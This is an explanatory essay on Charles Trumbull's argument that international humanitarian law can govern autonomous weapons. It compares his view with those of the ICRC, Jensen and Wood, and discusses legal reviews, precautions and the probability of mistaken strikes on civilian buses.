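# Charles Trumbull on applying distinction, proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons

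## Who Charles Trumbull is, and the weapons and rules at issue

Charles P. Trumbull IV is an American law professor and former State Department lawyer who writes about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He argues that international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law on conduct in armed conflict, can govern them. IHL sets out whom and what soldiers may attack, and how, and it binds both sides no matter who started the war.

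Trumbull worked at the State Department from 2008 to 2024, mostly in the Office of the Legal Adviser. For half of 2015 he was acting special envoy for closing the Guantanamo prison. His CV also lists work on the US delegation to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. He joined the delegation while working on law-of-war questions in Washington and became its deputy head during a posting to Geneva between 2020 and 2023. Since 2024 he has taught at the University of South Carolina. In 2025 he advised Ukraine's defence ministry on its policies for autonomous weapons and weapons reviews.

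His main statement of the argument is *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), an article of nearly eighty pages in the Emory International Law Review. Trumbull was still a government lawyer at the time, but he wrote in a personal capacity, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*. The article is therefore not a statement of US policy, though its conclusion is close to the position his government was defending in Geneva. He wrote two shorter pieces after leaving government. *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), an essay for the website Lawfare, advised the United States to help shape a new agreement that he thought was coming anyway, and to steer it towards testing, training and legal review. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), written with weapons designers in mind,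 appeared in Articles of War, a blog of the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. Much of his other scholarship is about civilian harm in war and how much of it the law tolerates.

The debate Trumbull joined began in earnest in 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report on autonomous weapons. CCW states held informal expert meetings and then, in 2016, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Campaigners and a growing number of governments wanted a ban or at least new rules, while most major military powers said IHL was enough. The disagreement continued after Trumbull's article was published. In November 2026 the CCW states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. So for now, militaries have to work with the rules Trumbull writes about.

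### Autonomy by degrees

Trumbull prefers to place weapons on a spectrum of autonomy, or several, rather than divide them into autonomous and ordinary ones. He borrows three dimensions from Paul Scharre, a writer on military autonomy: how the human and the machine work together, what task the machine performs, and how sophisticated its decision-making is. These dimensions can vary independently. For example, a modern missile may use sophisticated guidance to reach a target that a pilot chose, while a crude landmine goes off without anyone having decided on that particular victim.

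A semi-autonomous weapon can attack a target known to its operator or find an unknown one, but it cannot attack the unknown one without a human decision. Trumbull's example is the SGR A-1, a South Korean sentry system on the border with North Korea. Its sensors find and track possible targets by themselves, but a human must initiate lethal force. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop", where the loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. A homing munition is also semi-autonomous, because it can search a confined area for its target and follow it, but a person chose that target beforehand.

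Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives into what it finds. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, enemy radar, but not the individual radar or the exact time of the strike. The newer model can stay up for as long as nine hours. Trumbull also foresees "fully autonomous" weapons that would take over more of the decision, for example by assessing what counts as a military objective. France reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for a system close to this, one "capable of changing its own rules of operation". That definition probably excludes the Harpy. Trumbull and most countries use the broader definition, which includes it.

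Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the broad definition covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, some of which armies have had for decades. It also leaves borderline cases. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), describes a hypothetical sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area, and classes it as autonomous even though a commander can switch it off at any time. That gun and the SGR A-1 could share a barrel, a camera and most of their software, and their classification would depend on whether a person has to give the order to fire.

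This is part of why Trumbull dislikes the official term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, which came into use as part of the GGE's title. He calls it "an artificial and somewhat misleading construct". Nobody is sure what it includes, it carries political baggage, and it suggests that a clear line divides the spectrum. Later definitions give him some support, at least on the word "lethal", which now seems to exclude little. The draft text in CCW GGE (2025) stated that a system still counts if its users only damage objects with it. In September 2026, AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition that refers to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this wording is far too broad, because a weapon built purely to destroy equipment can also kill when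 debris lands on a town.

### Which weapons, and which uses

Under IHL, whether a weapon is unlawful in itself is a separate question from whether someone used a lawful weapon lawfully. The law forbids weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, meaning roughly that nobody can aim them at a specific military target. Some treaties also ban particular types of weapon, such as anti-personnel mines, for the states that join. A rifle is lawful in itself, but a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian with one commits a war crime.

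Trumbull holds that autonomy does not by its nature put a weapon in either of the forbidden classes. At this stage, a weapon's lawfulness depends on its design rather than the outcome of a single use, and designers can build an autonomous weapon that its users can direct. In the Lawfare essay, he writes that even a weapon that cannot reliably tell military objects from civilian ones everywhere could be lawful in some places, such as outside densely populated areas. If that is right, the legality of autonomous weapons depends mostly on the rules on use. Someone who wants them banned as a class must then either show that autonomy as such makes a weapon indiscriminate or persuade states to make new law.

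The most relevant rules on how weapons are used are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but Trumbull notes that distinction and proportionality are customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

**Distinction** (Articles 48 and 52) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets this test by its nature. A bridge may meet it while enemy supply trucks are crossing and fail it once the front has moved and only farmers use the bridge.

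**Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful, and the test is based on what the attacker expected rather than what later happened. An attack on an enemy tank might be lawful in an open field but unlawful in a crowded street, if destroying that one vehicle would be expected to kill dozens of civilians.

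**Feasible precautions** (Article 57) are the practically possible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Suppose an artillery officer hears that enemy troops have occupied a farmhouse. Article 57 would require the officer to check, perhaps by sending up a small drone, and to choose a shell no bigger than necessary. If a family then walks into the yard, the officer may have to call off the attack. If two targets would offer a similar military advantage, the officer must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

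The **legal review** rule (Article 36) requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For example, an army that wants a new type of grenade has its lawyers study the fragments, the blast and the intended use before issuing it to troops. According to Trumbull, very few states conduct such reviews, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy.

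### Whose duties they are

Words like "excessive" and "feasible" call for judgment about a particular situation, and with an autonomous weapon, part of that situation develops after the last human has acted. Trumbull argues that IHL can still be applied, because its duties bind the people who develop, approve and launch the weapon, and they cannot delegate those duties to machines. When a weapon rather than a soldier chooses what to attack and when, the legal test is whether those people's decisions were reasonable given the information they had, or should have had, at the time. He therefore thinks states should focus more on how to apply the existing rules to these weapons and less on whether to ban them.

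Trumbull's premise about delegation is strict in one way, because no commander can answer a charge by blaming the software. But it also makes his position permissive. A Harpy has no more grasp of proportionality than an artillery shell does, and on his premise it doesn't need any, provided that the person who launches it can judge in advance that what it is likely to hit will be lawful to hit. The entry in *Warfare* therefore applies the wrong test when it makes the common assumption that nobody could use such a machine unless it understood context and could tell combatants from civilians. The difficulty for Trumbull's position is how far in advance a person can sensibly judge whether the likely targets will be lawful.

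Trumbull sets aside the question of whether future weapons could make these judgments independently, which he calls "more technical and speculative". This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a long article, but it means he does not say what should happen if machines turn out to be better than officers at estimating civilian harm.

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, started from nearly that point in the same year but reached a different view of the law. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen examines each clause of Article 57 and finds that none requires human judgment. On this reading, the rules require an analysis but don't specify who or what must complete it. Jensen argues that the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible", and cites a 2019 speech by Paul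 Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said that human control is not a goal in itself under existing treaties. A companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), surveys governments' statements and concludes that, since governments have reached no consensus, the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, reading the same rules to require that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks make the judgments themselves.

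Jensen seems to infer too much from the lack of consensus. It shows that states have not adopted a new rule about human control, but it does not settle whom the existing rule addresses, and Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen reads that phrase broadly, to include commanders at every level and the people who research, review and approve a weapon, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. Trumbull could accept most of that. Jensen's best example, from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, does not fully support the argument either. An F-16 pilot in bad weather releases a bomb on a target that the pilot cannot see and has not checked, relying on the briefing and the aircraft's computer. The pilot exercised little judgment, but a targeting cell that included a lawyer had exercised human judgment in reviewing the target before take-off.

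Trumbull and Jensen disagree about what the machine must be able to do. Jensen writes that autonomous weapons must themselves be capable of applying precautions, including distinction, and of cancelling or suspending an attack. Taken literally, that test is harder for today's weapons to meet than Trumbull's. Jensen lists the Harpy among the autonomous weapons already in service, but it is not obvious how it would meet the requirement on precautions. For more capable machines, Trumbull's test would be the stricter one. If a future system weighed civilian harm more accurately than any officer could, Jensen would see no legal need for the officer to weigh it as well, but Trumbull would still require the officer to make their own judgment before launch.

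## Designing, testing and legally reviewing an autonomous weapon

Trumbull holds that an officer must judge before launch what an autonomous weapon is likely to hit. The officer can do that only if the weapon's designers and testers know how it behaves and have given it settings the officer can change. Much of the legal work therefore comes before any attack, starting with whether an army may use the weapon at all.

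### Weapons banned outright

IHL has two general bans on weapons. The ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury, also called unnecessary suffering, is easier to apply to autonomous weapons because it concerns what a weapon does to the people it hits. A drone that picks its own target causes the same wounds as a piloted drone with the same warhead, so autonomy shouldn't affect whether the weapon violates this ban. The dispute is about the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, which covers weapons that can't be aimed properly and weapons whose effects can't be limited as IHL requires.

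Trumbull holds that autonomy alone does not trigger this ban because it is a capability rather than a kind of weapon. Designers can use it for navigation, target identification or both, and it can make a weapon more precise, much as autopilot has made flying safer. He worries about poor technology and bad use, but neither identifies a class of weapon that lawyers could define in advance. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, also argues that critics misunderstand distinction when they infer that using these weapons breaks the rule because the machines cannot reliably tell targets from civilians.

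The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not claim that autonomy alone makes a weapon indiscriminate either, but its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, revised in December 2025, puts more weapons under the ban than Trumbull would. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". It is particularly concerned about machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, when this lets a weapon change how it functions after an attack has begun. It has similar doubts about swarms whose collective behaviour nobody programmed.

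The ICRC's case is stronger for weapons that change than for weapons that are merely opaque. Suppose nobody can say why software labels one shape a tank and another a tractor, but testers have run it ten thousand times and know how often it errs. Its users can then predict roughly what it will do, and the existing rule requires only that they can direct the weapon and limit its effects. An explanation would still help, mainly by showing them where the predictions might stop holding. The ICRC objects that predictions about complex swarms would rest on probabilities, but so do gunners' predictions of where a shell will land. The main problem with a swarm, or with a weapon that rewrites its own rules, is that past tests may be a poor guide to its next flight. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull accepts in his 2020 article that some unpredictability is inherent in these weapons but denies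 that this makes them unlawful.

The two sides also seem to set different standards for how widely a weapon must work. Trumbull allows that a weapon that fails in cities may be lawful elsewhere, while the ICRC requires that users be able to comply with IHL in all the "normal or expected circumstances" of use. The gap may be small in practice. If an army buys a weapon only for use against warships on the open sea, that is its normal use, and its performance in a harbour town is irrelevant to the ICRC's test. The same weapon could fail that test if the army bought it for general service.

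### What a legal review asks

Lawyers answer these questions in the legal review. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe American practice in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025). Reviewers ask whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they study how the military plans to use it, and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

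Whether an autonomous weapon is judged indiscriminate depends heavily on test results. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his 2020 article, Trumbull sees the review process as depending on reliability and predictability, meaning whether the weapon behaves consistently and as expected. The ICRC divides this into parts that testers could check separately. The target profile, which is the pattern of heat, shape, sound or movement that triggers a strike, has to describe military objectives and little else. The sensors have to detect that pattern accurately, the software has to respond to it correctly, and the munition has to hit the target the software selected.

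In his Articles of War post, Trumbull imagines a loitering drone that hunts armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises them with 99 percent accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on how many buses the drone encounters. If drones like this came across ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, they would pick out about ten of each, so half of their targets would be buses. In a desert with no buses, drones with the same test scores would never make that mistake. A reviewer therefore needs both figures, and needs to know where the army means to fly the drone.

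A weapon that does well in tests may also perform worse in the field. Trumbull notes that a weapon trained on synthetic (artificially generated) data may perform differently in a new environment. Peacetime testing can only partly reproduce the problems of war, which the ICRC says include hacking, false signals aimed at the sensors and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. Bryan Jack, a US Army lawyer, reported in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* (2025) that none of the technical experts at a symposium that May would predict how accurate these weapons will be, even in ten to fifteen years.

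Jack still considers existing law sufficient because, he argues, armies already use imperfect autonomous weapons, generally without breaking the law. He supports this with a list of weapons that have been used in combat, not a study of whom they hit, so the list is weak evidence that legal reviews are working.

### Weapons that change after review

A legal review assesses a particular weapon, but some weapons may change after the review. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review if machine learning changes how a system selects or engages targets. That seems very hard to do when the change happens in mid-flight. Designers can avoid the problem by freezing the software before launch and retraining it only between missions. The army can then test and review each new version.

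But armies at war may want new versions very often. Participants in the same symposium discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons' sensors no longer recognise them. A software update could fix this, but the enemy would then try something else. McKee and Colclough write that armies may need such updates within hours rather than weeks or months. They see a similar cycle in Ukraine, where each side quickly responds to the other's innovations with its own and both armies are moving towards autonomous weapons.

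US policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. In the Army, a central office of military lawyers normally conducts the review before troops receive the weapon. Its opinion lapses if soldiers later modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. It is unclear whether the tyre update would count. The weapon is still intended to destroy tanks, so a commander could argue that the old opinion holds. Under the ICRC's test, the army would need a new review because the update changes how the weapon selects targets. The ICRC's test seems safer here, because software retrained to accept tanks with tyres on them might also accept a farm trailer piled with tyres, and the army would not find that out without testing the new version.

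McKee and Colclough call the central process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up. They suggest letting unit lawyers do a first review, with final approval higher up. Headquarters could also approve a base system and leave later modifications to commanders and lawyers in theatre. The central office could set up a fast-track board that uses AI to sort urgent cases. They also want the Army to define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification, including when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

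These proposals are sensible ways to get a legal opinion sooner. But a lawyer can't judge the reliability of retrained software without new test results, and they deal much more with who signs the opinion than with who repeats the tests. Moving the decision closer to the front also gives it to lawyers whose commanders are waiting for the update.

### Building in room for human judgment

Reviewers can recommend limits on a weapon's use, but operators can apply them only if the designers made the weapon adjustable. In the Articles of War post, Trumbull wants operators to be able to set how long and over what area the drone searches, mark places it must not approach, such as the area within 500 feet of each school, and choose a smaller munition where civilians may be close to the target. He adds that these options are of little use unless operators have trained on the weapon.

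The ICRC wants designers to go further and let users watch the weapon's surroundings and switch it off in time. This may be difficult because jamming can cut the radio link to a remote operator, which is one reason for building autonomous weapons. For weapons that users cannot supervise, the ICRC calls for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. A 1907 treaty similarly required naval mines to be designed to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The ICRC also warns that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

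Engineers are studying another kind of control, which Jack describes as a "dial" for commanders. At a setting that made it strike more readily, the weapon would hit more real targets but also more things that are not targets, while a more cautious setting would spare more civilian objects but let more tanks escape. The dial would give commanders a choice, but it would also complicate the legal review because the weapon's error rates would differ at each setting. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Jack would rather make that limit a software option that commanders could use when they see fit.

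The best-known official rule on designing for human judgment is the US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when a weapon uses force. It also sets guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful, and makes senior officials responsible for overseeing development and testing. The directive is American policy, not international law, and the word "appropriate" gives those officials wide discretion. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to actual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have little chance to see how officials interpret the word.

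The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, updated it in January 2023 and did not revise it in 2025. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordering an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

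A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision, asking how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Writing for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande are more worried that the directive covers too little. Its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system does, but in their view people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. They want it to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If targeting decisions do move to such software, as they expect, an army could review every drone it has without ever examining the program that chooses what the drones attack.

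### From good practices to treaty duties

In 2020 Trumbull recommended that states develop non-binding good practices on quality control, testing, failsafes and training. According to The Regulatory Review, he thought a universal testing standard impractical because states reveal little about their weapons reviews and would find it hard to coordinate. His models were Directive 3000.09 and the CCW's Protocol V, which deals with explosive remnants of war, such as shells that failed to go off.

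By 2024 Trumbull wanted a treaty to require states to conduct legal reviews, perhaps throughout a weapon's life or before using it in a different environment. The treaty could also require rigorous testing, risk assessments and training. For the details, he again looked to Protocol V, which has a non-binding technical annex of suggested best practice. A similar annex for autonomous weapons could cover limits on time and area, self-deactivation and other precautions. He still did not support a universal testing standard, so states would keep much of their freedom over how to test and review their weapons.

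A treaty duty to review weapons makes sense because few states conduct reviews and several military powers have no treaty obligation to do so. The United States would have to change fairly little, since it already reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A treaty duty would also be harder to drop than a policy, which a new administration can rewrite in a few months. Negotiators could build on the GGE's existing agreement that reviews and risk assessments matter. A requirement to repeat the review before moving a weapon to a new environment would be particularly useful for weapons like the drone that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles.

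Trumbull's proposal leaves in place the secrecy he identified in 2020. A government could report that a weapon had passed its review, and other governments couldn't check. A duty to review also wouldn't settle what the reviewers should conclude. The ICRC calls reviews essential but not sufficient, partly because states disagree about which limits the existing rules impose. One country's lawyers might reject a weapon that keeps learning after launch while another's approve it with restrictions, and both countries would have complied with the treaty.

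Trumbull sees politics as the main obstacle. Many governments, especially in the Global South but also in Europe, have refused to focus on testing and review because they fear such measures would legitimise the weapons. He expects them to oppose any treaty with only procedural duties, even one that would protect civilians better than current law.

The history of landmines suggests that regulation does not have to prevent a ban. CCW states restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, and a year later most of the world's governments agreed to prohibit anti-personnel mines. Campaigners could reply that the ban took seventeen years, during which armies kept laying mines.

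## Applying the targeting rules to a decision to launch

After a weapon passes its legal review, a commander still has to decide whether to launch it at a particular time and place. The commander makes this decision with less information than usual if the weapon is autonomous. Trumbull writes in his Articles of War post that the operator will have picked a type of target, such as tanks, but will often not know which tank the weapon will attack, where, when or, in some cases, why. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should focus less on what operators can do after activating such a weapon and more on human judgment throughout the engagement.

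Trumbull distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The weapon may misidentify its target, or it may strike at a time or place where attacking even a correctly identified target would be unlawful. Different rules apply to each, so a precaution that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Misidentified targets

Suppose the weapon's sensors detect a school bus whose heat and outline resemble a tank's. Trumbull sees two legal problems here, one under the rules in Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I on doubt about whether a person or object is a lawful target, and the other under the duty to verify targets in Article 57(2).

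Trumbull says that Articles 50 and 52 prohibit attacks where there is doubt, which is stricter than their wording. When there is doubt, Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not being used for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. Article 52 also fits the bus poorly, because it addresses doubt about how people are using a civilian object, such as whether soldiers are sleeping in a school, while the drone's error is about what the object is. The duty to verify fits that error better, because it covers anything the attacker is about to hit.

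American guidance also leaves open how much doubt is acceptable. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to recognise a presumption of civilian status, but the manual still lets attackers proceed with "some doubt" under certain conditions. *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, a Lieber Institute commentary on the revision, treats the presumption as settled and says the real difficulty is knowing when uncertainty makes an attack indiscriminate. In the institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that advisers must now apply the presumption without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes it. In *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note that people tend to imagine a single threshold of "certain enough", and offer a framework for thinking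 about uncertainty instead.

A manual can leave "some doubt" undefined, but an engineer building an autonomous weapon has to choose the numerical level of confidence at which the software treats a shape as a tank and attacks.

### Unknown times and places

A loitering munition may strike hours or days after launch, miles from where it started. Even if the weapon never mistakes one thing for another, the commander still has to predict "the circumstances ruling at the time" of the strike, because a target's status under Article 52 depends on them.

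This is fairly easy for tanks, which are military objectives by nature and unlikely to change status, but much harder for bridges and phone towers, which civilians also use. A weapon sent to destroy a bridge on the enemy's supply route may identify the bridge correctly but arrive after the enemy has retreated, and so destroy a civilian object. The ICRC gives an example in which both identification and status are uncertain, a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape, and a truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry none by the afternoon. These problems are the main reason the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

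A commander who knows that the target will be a tank must still weigh the civilian harm under Article 51, and that harm depends on where the weapon finds the tank. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, but a strike on the same tank driving through a city could kill many of them, and an operator who isn't watching may not know they are there.

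Trumbull does not say whether a commander may average over those possibilities. Suppose 98 of the 100 square miles are empty farmland and the other two are a town. The average expected harm might be low enough to justify the launch, even though any strike in the town would be plainly disproportionate. The ICRC rules out averaging because it treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At activation, the user must therefore be able to judge that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and the whole period, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee.

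The ICRC's approach seems right when the commander can exclude the town from the search area, since Article 57 would require that anyway. The case is harder when the tanks are in the town, because the commander must then judge whether a strike there would be proportionate by itself, and may not be able to do so without knowing where in the town and at what time it would happen.

The military advantage is also uncertain. Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, assess it for an attack as a whole rather than for each part. The ICRC accepts that the value of destroying one radar can depend on a wider assault on the enemy's air defences. But it wants unconnected strikes judged separately, so a commander could not use the value of nine tanks destroyed in the desert to justify an excessive strike on a tenth in a market.

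### How often the drone would hit a bus

Trumbull does not calculate how likely his anti-armour drone is to hit a bus, given its 99 percent success with armoured vehicles and its one-in-ten error with school buses. The calculation below is not his. Suppose that the drone encounters vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it accepts as a target. If there are *b* buses for each armoured vehicle, the chance that it hits a bus is:

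0.10*b* ÷ (0.10*b* + 0.99)

With equal numbers of buses and armoured vehicles, the chance is about 9 percent. With nine buses for each armoured vehicle, it is about 48 percent, and with one bus for every 99 armoured vehicles, it is about 0.1 percent.

The same test scores can therefore support opposite legal conclusions. If the risk of a mistake is 48 percent, the commander is nearly as likely to destroy a bus as a tank, and could hardly claim to have directed the attack at a military objective or to have done everything feasible to verify the target. A 0.1 percent risk might be lower than in many attacks by human crews. Lawyers would probably disagree about the 9 percent case, since no treaty sets a maximum error rate.

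Schmitt and Schauss warn that their formulae are not meant to turn targeting into mechanical calculation. The same caution applies here, because the drone may never encounter an armoured vehicle, perhaps because the enemy has left the area. Every strike would then be a mistake. If each bus the drone encounters has an independent one-in-ten risk of being attacked, the drone is more likely than not to have attacked at least one after encountering seven, and the chance rises to 88 percent after twenty. A long search over ground the enemy has abandoned could be the most dangerous way to use this weapon, even though its test scores would be the same.

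The mistakes may not be independent either. The drone might reject most buses but always attack one model, which made up a tenth of the buses in the test. In a town whose schools use only that model, it would attack every bus it found. The commander would need to know which buses the drone mistakenly attacks as well as how many.

### What Trumbull's precautions change

Trumbull thinks the drone looks legally problematic "at first blush" because destroying one armoured vehicle has only modest value. He then suggests three precautions, each changing a different quantity, that he thinks could make the drone lawful to use.

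At night, a bus is likely to carry fewer people and unlikely to carry children, so launching then would sharply reduce the expected deaths from a mistaken strike. This makes a large difference to proportionality, but it doesn't make the drone any better at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle. The ICRC defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective, and an empty bus is still a civilian object. A commander who expects the drone to attack empty buses therefore still has a problem with distinction and verification. Damage to civilian objects also counts in the proportionality test, although a bus counts for much less than the children in it.

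Night use has other effects that Trumbull does not discuss. People are home from school and work at night, so a strike on a real armoured vehicle in a residential street might kill more of them at three in the morning than at noon. The drone's error rates could change too. The ICRC says that users need to know whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures affect the sensors. A cold, parked bus might look less like a tank on a heat sensor, or a camera might be less accurate in the dark, so the commander would need night-time test results.

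Trumbull reasons that keeping the drone at least 500 feet from every school would keep it away from most buses, which usually spend the night in school car parks. If there were nine buses for each armoured vehicle and the exclusion zones removed 95 percent of the buses, the chance of hitting one would fall from 48 percent to about 4 percent. This precaution contributes more to distinction and verification than the other two, but it depends heavily on launching at night, because the buses are on the roads during the day.

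The exclusion zones would also restrict the attacker very little. A circle with a radius of 500 feet covers less than 0.03 square miles, so zones around a hundred schools would take up less than three of the 100 square miles in Trumbull's earlier example. A commander would struggle to argue that this precaution was not feasible. However, the map may not show where the buses are. Some towns keep them at a depot, and in wartime people may have moved them or begun using them for evacuations. The enemy might also notice that vehicles parked beside schools survive, and move its own there.

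Trumbull suggests using a smaller munition in cities. This reduces the harm around an armoured vehicle that the drone has identified correctly, but it does not affect the chance of hitting a bus by mistake, and would probably not save anyone on board. A smaller munition may also be less likely to destroy the armoured vehicle, in which case the attacker would have to weigh less civilian harm against a smaller expected advantage.

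Trumbull concludes that after taking these precautions, the operator may still not know when or where the drone will strike but can be confident that it will not hit civilian objects or cause excessive harm. That is plausible for a night launch over countryside where the army knows where the buses are. It is much less convincing in a city whose residents are fleeing, because the operator could take all three precautions correctly and still have little idea what the drone would encounter.

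### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC takes a stricter view of such a launch. It says that activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or doesn't know what else might trigger one. On this reading, launching Trumbull's drone in a town on a school-day morning would be unlawful before the user reached the proportionality test, so the value of the armoured vehicles wouldn't matter.

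The two positions are closer when the precautions work. If an army has good reason to think that no buses remain within the drone's reach, it does not expect a bus to trigger a strike, and the ICRC's objection no longer applies. They differ over the risk that remains. The ICRC does not explain how likely a mistaken strike must be before a user should "expect" it. A 48 percent chance surely qualifies and a 0.1 percent chance probably does not, but 4 percent is much less clear.

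The ICRC also wants a treaty to limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and how many strikes they make. These limits would reduce the uncertainty in different ways:

- **Duration** limits how many vehicles the weapon encounters and how out of date the commander's information becomes.
- **Area** limits what the weapon can encounter, and makes it more realistic for someone to check the ground before launch.
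- **Scale** limits how often the same mistake can happen. This matters especially for large groups of drones with identical software, since a bus that fools one of them might fool them all.

Trumbull's own precautions include limits on time and area, so he could accept much of this as good practice. But the ICRC would make the limits compulsory, and would allow armies to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. That would rule out his suggestion of a smaller munition for attacks in cities. The ICRC points out that armies already use most autonomous weapons in places without civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them. This is good evidence that the limits are workable for systems such as ship defences, but weaker evidence for loitering munitions that search for vehicles to attack. The ICRC also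 observes that armies are moving towards more offensive weapons and a wider range of targets. Its paper does not propose a maximum number of hours or square miles, so negotiators would still have to set these.

Trumbull's example doesn't address the choice of weapon, because the commander has already settled on the autonomous drone. The ICRC points out that Article 57 covers this choice too, so the commander may have to use a remotely piloted drone instead if it could do the same job and let a person look at the vehicle before the strike. Heavy jamming might make this impossible, but the commander would need to consider the option before launching the autonomous drone.

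### Wood's argument about distinction

Wood argues that the same rule can require a commander to choose the autonomous weapon. His main claim is that distinction governs how weapons are used rather than the technologies themselves, so an autonomous weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target can still be lawful to use, just as a bomb can.

He considers an anti-tank weapon operating in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which it may attack by mistake. Wood says the use might be unlawful, depending on how important it is to destroy the enemy's armour, whether a more discriminate weapon is available and whether the risk to civilians outweighs the advantage. The ICRC would apparently call the launch indiscriminate whenever the user could expect the construction vehicles to trigger strikes. Both agree that context matters, but only Wood would let a large enough military advantage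 justify the expected mistakes.

His most detailed example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and he assumes that its importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed autonomous quadcopter would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He concludes that using the quadcopter would be lawful and using the bomb would normally be illegal, since the attacker could achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

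Wood argues that a machine is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker directs both the bomb and the quadcopter at the command centre, knowing that civilians inside will probably die. Wood is answering the obvious objection that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near its target, whereas the quadcopter singles them out.

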